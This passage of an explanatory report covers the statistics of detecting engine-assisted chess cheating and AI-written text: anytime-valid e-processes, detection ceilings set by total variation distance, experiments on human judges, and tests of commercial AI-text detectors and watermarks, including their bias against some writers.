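| 0, 1, 0 | On the hard position | 0 |
| 1, 0, 0 | Just before the hard position | −½ |

### Checking after every game

One game provides little evidence, so a detector has to combine evidence over time, and organisers will want to check it as it accumulates. With an ordinary statistical test, each extra check adds another chance of a false alarm. Regan imagines a professional who plays a tournament every two months for 25 years, 150 in all. Even if the player never cheats, there is a 78% chance that at least one tournament will produce a result that an honest player should get only once in 100 tournaments.

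Warnings against checking whether results are significant before deciding whether to collect more data date back to the 1940s, according to *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022). One statistician called this practice "sampling to a foregone conclusion". In a survey of more than 2,000 psychologists, 56% admitted doing it.

An e-process is a running measure of evidence that avoids the problem. It works like the fortune of a bettor who starts with 1 unit and bets on each game that the player is not honest. Each game multiplies the fortune by some factor. The bettor may use any rule to set the factor, provided that its average over honest games is at most 1. The bettor therefore cannot expect to profit if the player is honest, so a large fortune is evidence of dishonesty.

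The false-positive rate follows from a result called Ville's inequality. For an honest player,

P(the fortune ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

With α = 0.01, the organiser flags a player when the bettor's fortune reaches 100. To see why the bound holds, suppose the bettor stops on reaching 100. Since the bets are never favourable, the average final fortune can't exceed 1. If the bettor reached 100 more than 1% of the time, those successes alone would push the average above 1. The argument works however many games the player plays and however often the organiser checks.

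Turk and Polson set the factor by how unusual a game's order measures are compared with those of honest games. A game as unusual as only one honest game in 100 multiplies the fortune by 4.45, and a perfectly ordinary game multiplies it by 0.64. In one simulated match with heavy assistance, two very unusual games produced nearly all the growth. The fortune jumped to 45 in the fourth game, shrank to about 10 over the next five, and passed 100 in the tenth.

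The guarantee depends on a fair comparison. If the reference games predate a player's improvement, honest games will look unusual and the bets will favour the bettor. Turk and Polson acknowledge this, and also that treating the games in a match as independent is a simplification.

An organiser can monitor a player over any number of games without a correction, but monitoring many players does require one, although they write that it does not. If 10,000 honest players each have a lifetime false-positive rate of up to 1%, as many as 100 of them may eventually be flagged. Averaging the players' fortunes, which Turk and Polson suggest, keeps the error rate down but tests only whether somebody in the group cheated. To keep the chance of accusing even one of the 10,000 below 1%, an organiser could require a fortune of 1 million instead of 100, which takes about three times as many games to reach.

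### How the order measure performed in simulation

In their simulated matches, Turk and Polson set the alarm threshold at 100. The table gives the detection rate at each level of help and the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen assisted game gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Level of help | AUROC for one game | Detection rate over 60 games | Median games to a flag |
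|---|---|---|---|
| Subtle | 0.53 | 0.8% | not reported |
| Mild | 0.56 | 2.5% | not reported |
| Moderate | 0.62 | 46% | 27 |
| Blatant | 0.71 | 98% | 14 |

These levels are settings in a formula and don't correspond to a number of assisted moves, so a second simulation is easier to interpret. In matches of 40 games of 40 moves each, the detector had almost no power if the cheat had help on five or fewer moves per game. It caught 15% of cheats who had help on eight moves per game, 79% at twelve and all of them at twenty. The cheats in Keren's study gained the equivalent of 150 to 265 rating points from help on one or two moves, far fewer than the number at which this detector starts to work.

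Even these detection rates depend on how Turk and Polson simulated cheating, because their assisted players show exactly the pattern that the Lévy area measures. Honest players in the simulation play worse when the position is hard, whereas assisted players improve one move after a hard position, supposedly because of the delay in consulting an engine.

Real cheats need not behave this way. A chess player can consult an engine in a hard position and play its move on the same turn. If the quality of each move is any fixed multiple of that position's difficulty, the two terms in the formula cancel and A is zero. Honest players also average about zero, so A could not be used to distinguish such a cheat from them. The full detector uses five more measures of the same kind, but they added almost nothing in the simulation. When cheats had moderate help, the AUROC for one game was 0.624 with all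 six measures and 0.619 with A alone.

The order measure also misses a player who gets a little help on every move. Turk and Polson used two kinds of simulated cheats to compare it with a detector based on totals.

| Kind of cheating | AUROC, totals | AUROC, order measures | AUROC, both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little help on every move | 1.000 | 0.592 | 0.987 |
| Same moves, rearranged | 0.489 | 0.949 | 0.938 |

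Turk and Polson recommend using both together. The results support this for these two kinds of cheating, but the rearrangement affected whole games, and help on one or two moves would change the order much less. They say the next step is to add known engine moves to real games and see how many the method detects.

### A ceiling for every detector

A detector designed for a different pattern might do better than the Lévy area. Research on AI-written text provides a limit that applies to all detectors, including those nobody has invented yet. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved that

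AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

*Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) defines the total variation distance (TV) between two sources, such as human and AI writing, as the largest difference between the probabilities of any one event under the two sources. If 30% of AI essays and 10% of human essays fall into some category, TV is at least 0.2. It is 0 if the sources are identical and 1 if they never produce the same text.

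The set of texts a detector flags is an event, so by this definition the detector's detection rate can exceed its false-positive rate by at most TV. AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate as the detector becomes less strict. The highest possible curve starts at a detection rate of TV, rises at 45 degrees until it reaches 1 and then stays there. AUROC is therefore at most the area under that curve, ½ + TV − TV²/2.

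For TV = 0.2, the limit is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. The limit on the detection rate is more informative for anyone making accusations. With the same TV and a false-positive rate of 1%, no detector can catch more than 21% of the AI texts. Catching 90% at that false-positive rate would require a TV of at least 0.89.

The theorem holds for any two sources, so it also applies to a chess player's honest and assisted games. Suppose a player uses an engine in one game out of ten and plays the others honestly. TV between this player's games and an honest player's is at most 0.1, however blatant the help, because nine-tenths of the games come from the same source. If an investigator examines one game at random, the AUROC can't exceed 0.595.

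Nobody has measured total variation distance (TV) for lightly assisted chess, and it is hard to estimate even for text. Sadasivan and colleagues argue that detection will become harder because better language models will write more like people, which will shrink TV. They tested this with small networks trained on artificial three-word sequences, and with four sizes of GPT-2, a 2019 language model whose vocabulary they sorted into five groups. In both tests, TV fell as the models grew. This is weak evidence about modern chatbots, whose makers train them to answer in a particular style as well as to imitate human text.

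### More samples from the same source

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept the bound but object to applying it to one text at a time. Someone investigating a suspected bot on social media can collect hundreds of its posts. The relevant distance is then between whole collections. If the two sources differ at all, this distance approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of independent samples grows, so enough samples will always separate them.

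Suppose one coin lands heads 45% of the time and another 55%. The total variation distance (TV) between them for a single flip is 0.1, so one flip is very weak evidence of which coin was used. If you guess the 55% coin whenever more than half the flips are heads, and the other coin otherwise, you will be wrong about 16% of the time after 100 flips and about 2% of the time after 400.

According to Chakraborty and colleagues, the number of samples needed to detect AI text grows as 1/TV², where TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of human and AI text. Halving this distance therefore quadruples the number of samples needed. Even more are needed if the samples depend on each other, as sentences on the same topic do.

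They also tested the idea on real text. A simple detector based on word counts had an AUROC of 73% when it judged one passage and 97% when it judged two from the same source. The theory predicts an improvement, but this one is surprisingly large. If the detector's scores followed bell curves of equal width, a second independent passage would raise the AUROC only to about 81%. Some of the improvement may therefore come from how they built the pairs and trained the detector on them.

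The reply works only if every sample comes from the same source. That may be a reasonable assumption for a bot that writes all its posts with one model. A university with a single essay has no other samples, and a student's earlier essays help only if the student used AI for those too. Occasional help also takes much more data to detect. If a player cheats in one game out of five, TV per game is a fifth of what it would be if they cheated in every game, so by the 1/TV² rule an investigator might need up to 25 times as many games.

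More games also magnify the effect of an outdated rating. If a player had help on one move per game, combining 19 of the nine-game tournaments would bring the average z-score to about 5, enough to presume cheating in over-the-board play. But a rating that is 200 points too low produces about the same number of extra matches, so an honest player with such a rating would also reach z = 5 after about as many games. A successful cheat's rating would rise, which would increase the expected number of matches and hide part of the excess.

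The ceiling also depends on what evidence the detector examines. Adding another kind of evidence to the moves, such as thinking times or the result of searching the player, can raise the total variation distance between honest and assisted play but cannot lower it. For example, a search may find a phone on a cheat whose moves are statistically indistinguishable from honest play.

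## Experiments in which people try to spot hidden help

An opponent may notice clues that a count of engine matches leaves out, such as a strange retreat or a long pause before an obvious move. David Smerdon, a grandmaster and economist at the University of Queensland, and his graduate student Jordan von Hippel ran two experiments to measure how often the resulting suspicions are right.

### A tournament with assigned cheats

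In the first experiment, eight players rated between about 1700 and 2300 each played every other player twice online, for a total of 56 games, without knowing who their opponents were. Before each round, the researchers told some players that they would be cheats. During the game, those players received the top choices of the engine Stockfish at moments the researchers judged critical. Von Hippel explains in *The Intricacies of Detecting Chess Cheaters* that the researchers wanted to imitate an accomplice who passes on an occasional move, as in the French team's scandal at the 2010 Chess Olympiad. The cheats could ignore a suggestion, and sometimes did to avoid suspicion.

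After the last round, players could file complaints against past opponents. They gained one point for a correct complaint and lost one for a false complaint. A cheat lost 1.5 points if the opponent complained about that game. The researchers paid players according to their final points, so players had a reason to cheat discreetly and to catch others.

PedroPinhata reports in *People Overestimate Their Ability To Catch Cheaters, Chess Grandmaster And Researcher Reveals* that 69% of the complaints were correct. Smerdon called this better than the 50% expected by chance, but "not a whole lot better".

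However, 50% is the chance level only if half the opponents had help. Someone who accuses opponents at random will be right as often as opponents cheat, and Smerdon and von Hippel have not said how often that was. For the second experiment, they picked 72 of the 112 performances in the 56 games, counting each side separately, as a balanced set of assisted and honest play. If that means 36 of each, then between 36 and 76 of the 112 performances were assisted, or 32% to 68%. The accusers did more than twice as well as chance if the share was 32%, but no better than chance if it was 68%.

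A correct complaint won one point and a wrong one lost one, so complaining raised a player's score on average only if the complaint was more than 50% likely to be right. Because players could keep quiet about doubtful games, the 69% figure doesn't measure how many cheats escaped.

### Seven games for thousands of judges

For the second experiment, the researchers put the 72 performances into an online survey in eight languages. Each respondent judged seven performances and saw the moves, graphs of the engine's evaluation and the time spent on each move, and both players' ratings, randomly shifted by up to 50 points. The survey had a public leaderboard, and Smerdon, writing as smurfo in *Can You Catch A Chess Cheater?*, promised cash prizes for the top scorers.

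The respondents were right about 54% of the time. Stronger players did somewhat better. Experience made the most difference, but even people who had played for more than ten years were right only 58% of the time. Fabiano Caruana got three out of seven right.

Sources give different sample sizes for Smerdon and von Hippel's survey. Von Hippel wrote of more than 10,000 participants while the survey was still open. Chessable, the chess-course company that supported the research, later reported 6,769 players from 140 countries. PedroPinhata reports that more than 4,000 people took the test and verified their ratings. The smaller figures may reflect successively stricter selections from the same survey, but the researchers have not explained the exclusions. They also appear not to have published a paper on either experiment, so the results come from talks, interviews and blog posts.

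The 4,000 people made seven judgments each, which is too many for lucky guessing to explain a result four points above 50%. But the judgments covered only 72 performances by eight players, and other games could have been easier or harder to judge.

Forty-five people got all seven right and won prizes. About 78 out of 10,000 people would get all seven right by flipping coins, so these scores aren't evidence of a rare talent.

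An accuracy of 58% would be of little use on a chess site. Suppose one performance in 50 is assisted, in line with the upper end of Regan's estimate for online players, and an experienced player judges both honest and assisted performances correctly 58% of the time. Out of 10,000 performances, this player would flag 116 of the 200 assisted ones and 4,116 of the 9,800 honest ones, or about 35 honest performances for every assisted one.

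### What sets off suspicion

In the tournament, the best predictor of an accusation was how many blunders the accuser had made, whether or not the opponent had help. Neither the number of engine moves the opponent played nor the rating gap made a difference. Smerdon suspects that people unknowingly blame others for their own bad play.

People make a similar mistake in other games. *Poor lie detection related to an under-reliance on statistical cues* describes experiments with a game in which players could lie. The paper compares the participants with an accurate lie detector, which relied mainly on how surprising a claim was. The participants gave too little weight to surprise and too much to whether they had lost and whether they had lied themselves. In one experiment, they caught only 36% of the lies.

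Suspicion also seemed to hurt performance. Smerdon's players did worse in games where they thought they faced a cheat, and for the rest of the tournament. Most described feeling powerless. Cause and effect are hard to separate, because playing badly makes people suspicious and a player in poor form will have several bad games anyway.

The cheats played better overall when they had help, but their unaided moves got worse. Smerdon says they were distracted and felt a bit guilty. Estimates of a large rating gain from one or two engine moves, such as Keren's, assume the player's other moves stay as good as usual. Weaker unaided moves would reduce the gain, but would also lower the match rate and make the cheat harder to catch with a test based on totals. Smerdon acknowledges that cheats may learn, with practice, to cope.

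### Strong players who were not expecting an engine

Everyone in Smerdon's tournament knew that some opponents would cheat, but Raúl Sánchez García of the Polytechnic University of Madrid and Héctor Laiz Ibáñez of the University of León ran an experiment without that warning. They divided 24 Spanish men rated between 2100 and 2500 into three groups. One had no help, another could use an engine throughout, and the third could ask for help three times a game. Randomly paired players played each other in two ten-minute games, with five seconds added per move, and were interviewed separately afterwards.

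In *Cheating in Online Chess (Part 1)*, Sánchez García and Laiz Ibáñez report that the players with unlimited help won every game except for one draw, yet only one of the unaided players suspected his opponent of using an engine. The unaided players thought they were in an ordinary study of decision-making, and both groups assumed that everyone played under the same conditions. Like the liars in the other experiments, the assisted players judged others by their own behavior and expected their opponents to have engines too. They were therefore more suspicious of their opponents than the unaided players were.

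When players did become suspicious, it was usually after a move that made no sense for a human to play, a sudden change in the quality of play, or erratic timing. Even so, the researchers found that players could not reliably tell who had help. These findings are preliminary and come from interviews, so they include no error rates.

The group with three requests per game got the engine's best move and its evaluation of the position. Laiz Ibáñez and Sánchez García report in *Cheating in Online Chess (Part II)* that these players generally found the evaluation more useful, because a single move could be confusing without the moves meant to follow it. One player misheard a move, said he had doubts about it and played it anyway. The group did not feel that three requests gave them a large advantage, but they all thought they would use the requests much better after 200 to 300 games.

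### Exam markers who were not expecting AI

In summer 2023, Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues used fake student accounts to submit 63 unedited GPT-4 answers to five online psychology exams at the University of Reading (*A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, 2024). GPT-4 was then OpenAI's latest model. The markers, who had no warning, received these scripts along with 1,134 from real students.

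The markers flagged four of the 63 scripts (6%) for any kind of poor practice or misconduct, and mentioned AI in only two cases. All four were sets of short answers. The markers flagged none of the 17 AI essays. On average, the AI scripts scored about half a grade class higher than the students' work, although the three in a final-year module scored lower than most of the students' work there.

The markers knew about the problem. The university banned AI in exams and advised markers to look for answers that seemed too good to be true, material from outside the course, and citations that did not support the argument. Some markers had put exam questions into ChatGPT to compare its answers with suspicious scripts.

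Scarfe and colleagues do not report what share of real students' scripts the markers flagged. If it was 6%, the same as for the AI scripts, a flag was no evidence of AI use. The share would be hard to interpret even if it were known, because some of the real students had probably used AI too.

People detect more AI writing when they are asked to look for it, but they often wrongly suspect more honest writers too. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, includes a study in which 63 German university lecturers recognised 57% of AI texts and 64% of human ones, mistaking the other 36% of human texts for AI. If 5% of scripts came from AI, as at Reading, lecturers with those error rates would accuse 12 honest students for every correct accusation.

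Other teachers have also had trouble spotting AI writing. In *Can educators distinguish between medical student and generative AI‐authored reflections?*, 28 medical educators correctly judged an average of 2.7 reflections out of four, where guessing would average two. In *Can AI Write MCQs?*, nurse educators judged whether a person or AI had written multiple-choice exam questions and were right 51.4% of the time, but the researchers had refined and screened the AI's questions first.

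*Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) also found that readers performed at chance when judging whether news texts were AI-written, but this is weak evidence. Humans wrote only about 2% of the texts, and the AI models were old. The reported numbers are also inconsistent, since 1,054 participants who each judged at least five texts would have made over 5,000 judgments, but the paper reports 2,318.

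### Readers who can recognise AI writing

Some people are much better at spotting AI-written text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid freelancers to judge magazine and newspaper articles of under 1,000 words. Humans wrote half of the articles, and a language model wrote the other half from the same titles and subtitles. Of the first five readers, four rarely or never used language models for writing and did about as well as chance. The fifth, who edited AI text every day, was almost perfect. The researchers then hired four more people with a similar background, who all did well on the same articles.

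| Judges | Texts | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading markers, not warned | 63 AI exam scripts | 6% | not reported |
| German lecturers | Academic texts | 57% | 36% |
| Four readers with little AI writing experience | 60 articles | 57% | about 52% |
| Five frequent users, average | Same 60 articles | 93% | 3% |
| Five frequent users, majority vote | 300 articles | 99% | 0% |

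The five frequent users then judged 300 articles, 150 of them written by humans. The researchers had paraphrased some of the articles or told the model to disguise them. The users' majority vote misjudged only one article, which was AI-written. It made no errors on the human articles, but its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 2%.

Individual experts were less reliable. One wrongly flagged 30% of the human-written articles in one batch as AI-generated. Another caught most of the text from OpenAI's GPT-4o but only 17% from its newer o1-pro, and none once the researchers told o1-pro to disguise its usual style. This expert had taken contractions and slang as signs of a human writer.

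The vote worked because the experts noticed different things. About two-thirds of the undisguised articles by GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet contained the name Emily or Sarah, but only one expert noticed AI's choice of names. Others looked for lists of three, quotations that all sounded alike, or words that AI overuses. The inexperienced readers suspected any unusual word or neutral tone, so they accused many human writers of using AI. They were also confident, rating their certainty at 4.0 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.4 for the experts.

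### Why some judges are better

Practice helps people spot AI text if they find out whether they were right. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of passages of about 100 words, one human and one by GPT-4o. Readers who learned the answer after each pair chose correctly 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for those who did not. Readers without feedback tended to assume that the passage that was easier to read was human. Their accuracy was lowest, below 50%, when they were most confident.

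How often the Czech readers used AI made no measurable difference to how well they detected it, which seems to contradict Russell and colleagues. But using a chatbot is different from editing AI text for a living, because people who edit it every day read a great deal of writing whose origin they already know. That trains them in much the same way as feedback trained the Czech readers. The two studies also differed in language and text length.

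This may explain why long experience does so little to help chess players spot cheats. They see thousands of games but rarely learn which opponents had an engine, so they have few chances to correct a wrong theory. Their task is also harder, because Smerdon's cheats received only occasional engine moves, while the AI articles were written entirely by machine. Russell and colleagues did not test whether their experts could find two AI-written sentences in an otherwise human essay.

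Nobody appears to have repeated their experiment with the models of 2026. For a related test, described in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) had people chat briefly with a person and a machine at the same time. With suitable instructions, three AI systems passed as the human at least half the time. We can infer little from this about experienced editors reading whole articles. Software has kept up better. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) found that the latest language models recognise AI text with almost no false positives.

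### What is missing from the laboratory

A cheat in Smerdon's tournament risked 1.5 points and a little money, whereas Shevchenko lost his title and received a three-year ban. So real cheats have more reason to practise and to hide their cheating. They may also be more nervous, which an opponent could notice across the board but not online. Real cheats also choose to cheat, while Smerdon's players cheated because he assigned them the role.

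The judges also had little at stake. A player lost one point for a false complaint, and Russell's readers earned $2 per article whatever they answered. Judges might want more evidence before calling a text AI-generated if a wrong answer could end a student's degree.

Participants in the experiments also lacked information that real judges often have. Smerdon's players did not know whom they were facing, so they couldn't compare an opponent's moves with earlier games. The Reading markers graded anonymous scripts and couldn't compare them with the students' other essays.

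The Reading markers were the only judges in these experiments who could have started a real misconduct case, and they flagged very few AI scripts. Scarfe and colleagues' figures do not show whether the markers failed to notice the AI or suspected it but thought their doubts too weak to report.

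## AI-text detectors and tests on texts of known origin

An essay has no equivalent of a chess engine's best move, and students have no rating for how closely their honest writing resembles a chatbot's. Language models and their writing styles also change every few months. Detectors therefore compare a text with a language model's predictions or a collection of examples, or check it for a secret pattern that the model's maker has added to its output.

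### How predictable the text is

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. A likelihood detector runs a finished text through such a model and checks how probable each token was. AI text is usually the more predictable. Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026), in *Different Time, Different Language*, measure this as entropy:

H = −(1/N) × Σ log P(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)

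Here N is the number of tokens, and P is the probability the model assigned to token wᵢ given the tokens before it. Many detectors instead use perplexity, which is e raised to the power H. If every token had a probability of one in ten, the perplexity would be 10.

Al Ali and colleagues scored Czech texts, mostly from newspapers and magazines. The human texts had an average entropy of 3.30 with a standard deviation of 0.27, and GPT-4o's versions averaged 2.14 with a standard deviation of 0.29. These averages correspond to perplexities of about 27 and 8.5. If both groups follow bell curves, a cutoff of 2.72, halfway between the averages, would catch about 98% of the AI texts and wrongly flag about 2% of the human ones.

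The same cutoff would be useless for academic writing. Czech thesis abstracts from 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, averaged 2.34 with a standard deviation of 0.36, so the cutoff would flag about 86% of them. Some newer detectors, such as Binoculars, compare the probabilities that two language models give to the same text. This comparison partly accounts for how predictable the subject is, much as Regan's full test accounts for easy positions.

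### Classifiers trained on examples

To build a trained classifier, developers collect human texts, have language models write counterparts, and adjust a neural network until it can tell them apart. They don't choose which features it uses, so it may rely on irrelevant ones. Al Ali and colleagues trained a classifier that was 99% accurate on the kind of text it was trained on. It flagged 28% of essays by Czech schoolchildren as AI-written, and 58% after the researchers replaced an unusual type of space character with ordinary spaces. They suspect it had learned to treat rare characters as a sign of a human writer.

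Researchers disagree about whether classifiers mostly measure predictability too. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) argues that training only amplifies a measure of typicality already present in the underlying language model. Al Ali and colleagues found weak correlations, averaging 0.2 or less, between entropy and their detectors' scores. The answer matters because a detector that relies on predictability will tend to wrongly flag the work of people who write simply or formally.

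### Watermarks

A watermark gives detectors a reference point that ordinary text lacks. In the scheme from *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), the software picks a secret list of favoured tokens before the model chooses each token. The list changes with the preceding text but always contains the same share, γ (gamma), of the vocabulary. The software makes the model more likely to choose favoured tokens, while a person who doesn't know the lists uses favoured tokens at a rate of about γ.

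Someone who can recreate the lists counts the favoured tokens, G, in a text of T tokens and calculates

z = (G − γT) ÷ √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Suppose γ is 0.5 and 140 of 200 tokens are favoured. Without a watermark, the expected number is 100 and the standard deviation is √50 = 7.07, so z = 40 ÷ 7.07, or about 5.7. Text without the watermark would score this high about once in 130 million tries. This is Regan's coin-flip calculation, except that the watermark's designer sets the odds and doesn't have to estimate them.

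The test is weaker on short texts. If 35 of 50 tokens are favoured, the share is still 70% but z is only 2.8. The bell curve puts the chance of that result at one in 430, while an exact calculation puts it at one in 300. *A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) likewise found that the z-test's real false-positive rate was higher than the theoretical one. Mixed authorship also weakens the signal. If a student wrote half of the 200 tokens and the model wrote the rest, about 120 would be favoured and z would again be 2.8.

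Developers can strengthen the watermark by favouring the listed tokens more heavily, but this makes the text worse, according to *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024).

*Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* points out that a watermark test avoids the bias that affects other detectors because it makes no assumption about the writer's style. But it can't detect text from a model that doesn't add a watermark. OpenAI has not released a watermarking tool and says it is wary of stigmatising people who use AI to improve their English, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026). The detectors in the tests below work without watermarks.

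### Bias against non-native writers

The best-known test of early detectors found that they often wrongly flagged second-language writing as AI-generated. Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, ran seven detectors on 91 essays for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays and 5% of the American ones. Of the TOEFL essays, 18 were flagged by all seven detectors and 89 by at least one. The same detectors flagged up to 100% of 31 admissions essays written by ChatGPT.

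The 18 essays that every detector flagged were more predictable than the rest. To test whether vocabulary was the cause, Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT simplify the wording of the American essays, and the share flagged rose from 5% to 57%. When ChatGPT made the wording of the TOEFL essays more complex, the share flagged fell. ChatGPT's involvement alone can't explain why the rates moved in opposite directions, since it made both edits.

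The samples were small, however, and the two groups differed in age and task as well as language. Most of the detectors relied on GPT-2, which was then four years old. Later tests on the same essays, and one on Czech essays, found much smaller gaps.

| Test | Detector | Non-native essays flagged | Native essays flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | Seven early detectors, average | 61% | 5% |
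| Al Ali and colleagues, same essays | Plagramme | 23% | 0% |
| GPTZero, same essays (vendor's claim) | GPTZero 5.0 | 0% | 0% |
| Al Ali and colleagues, Czech essays | Plagramme | 2% | 1% |

The vendor's result is weaker evidence than the others because the essays have been public since 2023, so a company can check its detector against them before release. Even on new essays, a detector with a true false-positive rate of about 3% could produce no false positives in 91.

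The predictability of non-native writing also varies by language. Al Ali and colleagues found that non-native writers of Czech were less predictable than native schoolchildren, apparently because their grammar and spelling mistakes were hard for the language model to predict. In English, a limited vocabulary seems to outweigh such mistakes and make the writing more predictable. Even in English, Plagramme's scores had almost no correlation with entropy, so something other than predictability must explain why it flagged 23% of the TOEFL essays.

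Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, tested detectors on real applications to an American master's programme in public policy. GPTZero wrongly flagged at least one essay from 0.8% of those who applied in the three years before ChatGPT, and Pangram, another commercial detector, did so for 0.3%. Each applicant submitted at least five essays, so GPTZero's rate is roughly 0.16% per essay if the errors are independent. International applicants and people who had taken an English test were no more likely to be flagged. However, they were applying to a competitive programme taught in English, so the result may not hold for people still learning the language.

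Freely available detectors have a worse record. *Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection* (Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 of them on 41,743 essays by American school students, about a quarter of whom were learning English. Most of the detectors were more likely to flag the learners' essays, and the risk was greater for non-White learners than for White ones. The differences were usually small after adjusting for essay length and perplexity, but in four detectors being an English learner had a substantial effect.

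Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, compared manuscripts by non-native speakers before and after editing, instead of comparing different groups of writers. They obtained 135,389 manuscripts, along with versions corrected by native-speaking editors, from Wordvice, an editing company where Jeong works. If non-native English triggered the detectors, they should have flagged fewer manuscripts after editing. Among texts from before ChatGPT, the share flagged by a classifier called MAGE fell from 17% to under 8%, but the share flagged by Fast-DetectGPT, a likelihood detector, rose from 25% to about 31%. Non-native English therefore doesn't shift every detector's flag rate in the same direction.

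### Commercial detectors

A fair test of a detector needs human texts that could not have been written with AI, so researchers usually use texts written before ChatGPT's release. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that detectors flagged 9–15% of research abstracts from 2023 to 2025, but nobody knows how many of those flags were errors because some of the abstracts may have been written with AI.

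Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, collected 1,992 passages written by people before 2020, ranging from restaurant reviews to novels, and had four language models each write a counterpart to every passage. The commercial detectors they tested rarely flagged the human passages, but an open-source classifier trained on GPT-2's output flagged 95% of them at a threshold of 0.5.

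Epoch AI repeated the test with newer models and the detector versions available in June 2026. Its 495 human passages came from 99 well-known bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. Three language models wrote one set of 297 passages from simple instructions and another imitating particular authors. The detectors caught nearly all of the first set but missed 10–18% of the second, including 24–29% of the imitations of scientific writing.

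Desai and colleagues, one of whom works at the detector company Pangram, asked general-purpose language models who had written each of 36,427 documents from 24 public collections. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon did as well as the latest version of Pangram's detector. Another model, GPT-6.1 Sol, cost $27 per 1,000 documents, compared with $376 for Pangram. Language models can also generate explanations for their verdicts, which most commercial detectors can't do.

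| Test | Detector | False-positive rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas, threshold 0.5 | Pangram | 0% | 97–99% |
| | GPTZero | 0.7% | 97–99.7% |
| | Originality.ai | 0.1% | 63–97% |
| Epoch AI | Pangram | 0% | 100%; imitations 90% |
| | GPTZero | 0% | 99%; imitations 89% |
| | Originality.ai | 4% | 99.7%; imitations 82% |
| Desai and colleagues | Pangram 4.1 | 0% | 97% |
| | Gemini 4 Carbon | 0.01% | 97% |

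Vendors advertise false-positive rates below 1%, and independent tests of GPTZero and Pangram on ordinary human prose support those claims. Some tests found no false positives, but this does not prove that a detector never errs. A detector with a true false-positive rate of about 0.6% could still flag none of 495 passages, and one with a rate of about 0.03% could flag none of the 9,687 human documents that Desai and colleagues used for this measurement.

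Originality.ai's results also show that a detector's performance in one test is a poor guide to its performance in another. In Jabarian and Imas's sample, it flagged almost no human texts as AI but missed many AI texts. In Epoch AI's sample, it caught nearly all the AI texts produced with simple prompts but also flagged 19 human texts. The two tests used different texts, models and versions of the detector.

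### Thresholds and short texts

Most detectors produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a text is flagged. *Who Writes What* (2025) reproduces a warning from RAID, a public benchmark, that GLTR, an older likelihood detector, flagged 99.3% of human texts at a threshold of 0.5 and 0.05% at a threshold of 0.95. The halfway point can therefore be a meaningless threshold. This may also explain why GLTR flagged almost every human manuscript when Park and colleagues ran it with its standard settings.

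The threshold that best separates human from AI texts also varies by genre. For Pangram, Jabarian and Imas found that it was 0.002 on restaurant reviews and 1.0 on novels. They chose these thresholds using the same passages on which they measured errors, so the resulting error rates are a best case. The table above uses their results at a fixed threshold instead.

They suggest that an institution first decide how many false accusations it can tolerate and then set the threshold to match. This requires a large sample of the institution's own texts that are known to be written by humans. With only 200 old essays, a limit of 0.5% would allow one false positive, so the threshold would depend on a single essay.

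Short texts give a detector less evidence, which lowers the limit that total variation distance sets on its performance. On passages of under 50 words, false-positive rates reached 2.5% for Pangram and 3.3% for GPTZero, both on restaurant reviews. Pangram still rated an AI passage as more likely to be AI-written than a human one at least 96% of the time, but GPTZero did so as little as 78% of the time. Originality.ai returned no score for some of the passages because they were too short.

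### What an average can hide

A detector can have a low overall false-positive rate and still often flag honest students who write in a particular style. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 honest students write in a style the detector wrongly flags 20% of the time, and that it wrongly flags the others 0.1% of the time. It will flag about 100 of the 500 and about 10 of the other 9,500. The overall false-positive rate is only 1.1%, but more than 90% of the students wrongly flagged come from the 5% who write in that style.

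Real detectors show similar differences. In Epoch AI's test, 16 of Originality.ai's 19 false positives were fiction. The detector's false-positive rate was 10% for fiction and about 1% for blogs and scientific writing. *Amplifying, Not Learning* describes a more extreme case in which a public detector with a nominal false-positive rate of 1% flagged 56% of formal essays by native English speakers.

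A benchmark can reveal such a group only if it includes enough texts by the group's members. The human passages in Epoch AI's test came from established authors, so a perfect score doesn't show how well a detector works on first-year students' writing. Desai and colleagues excluded all non-English texts from their false-positive figures because some might have been machine translations. Averages by nationality or first language can also hide differences, since the same person may write a formulaic lab report and a chatty blog post.

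### When a new model arrives

A detector can suddenly lose its accuracy when a company releases a new model. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 versions of language models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba rewrite 4,000 abstracts published between 2009 and 2018. They then trained classifiers and set each to flag 1% of human-written abstracts.

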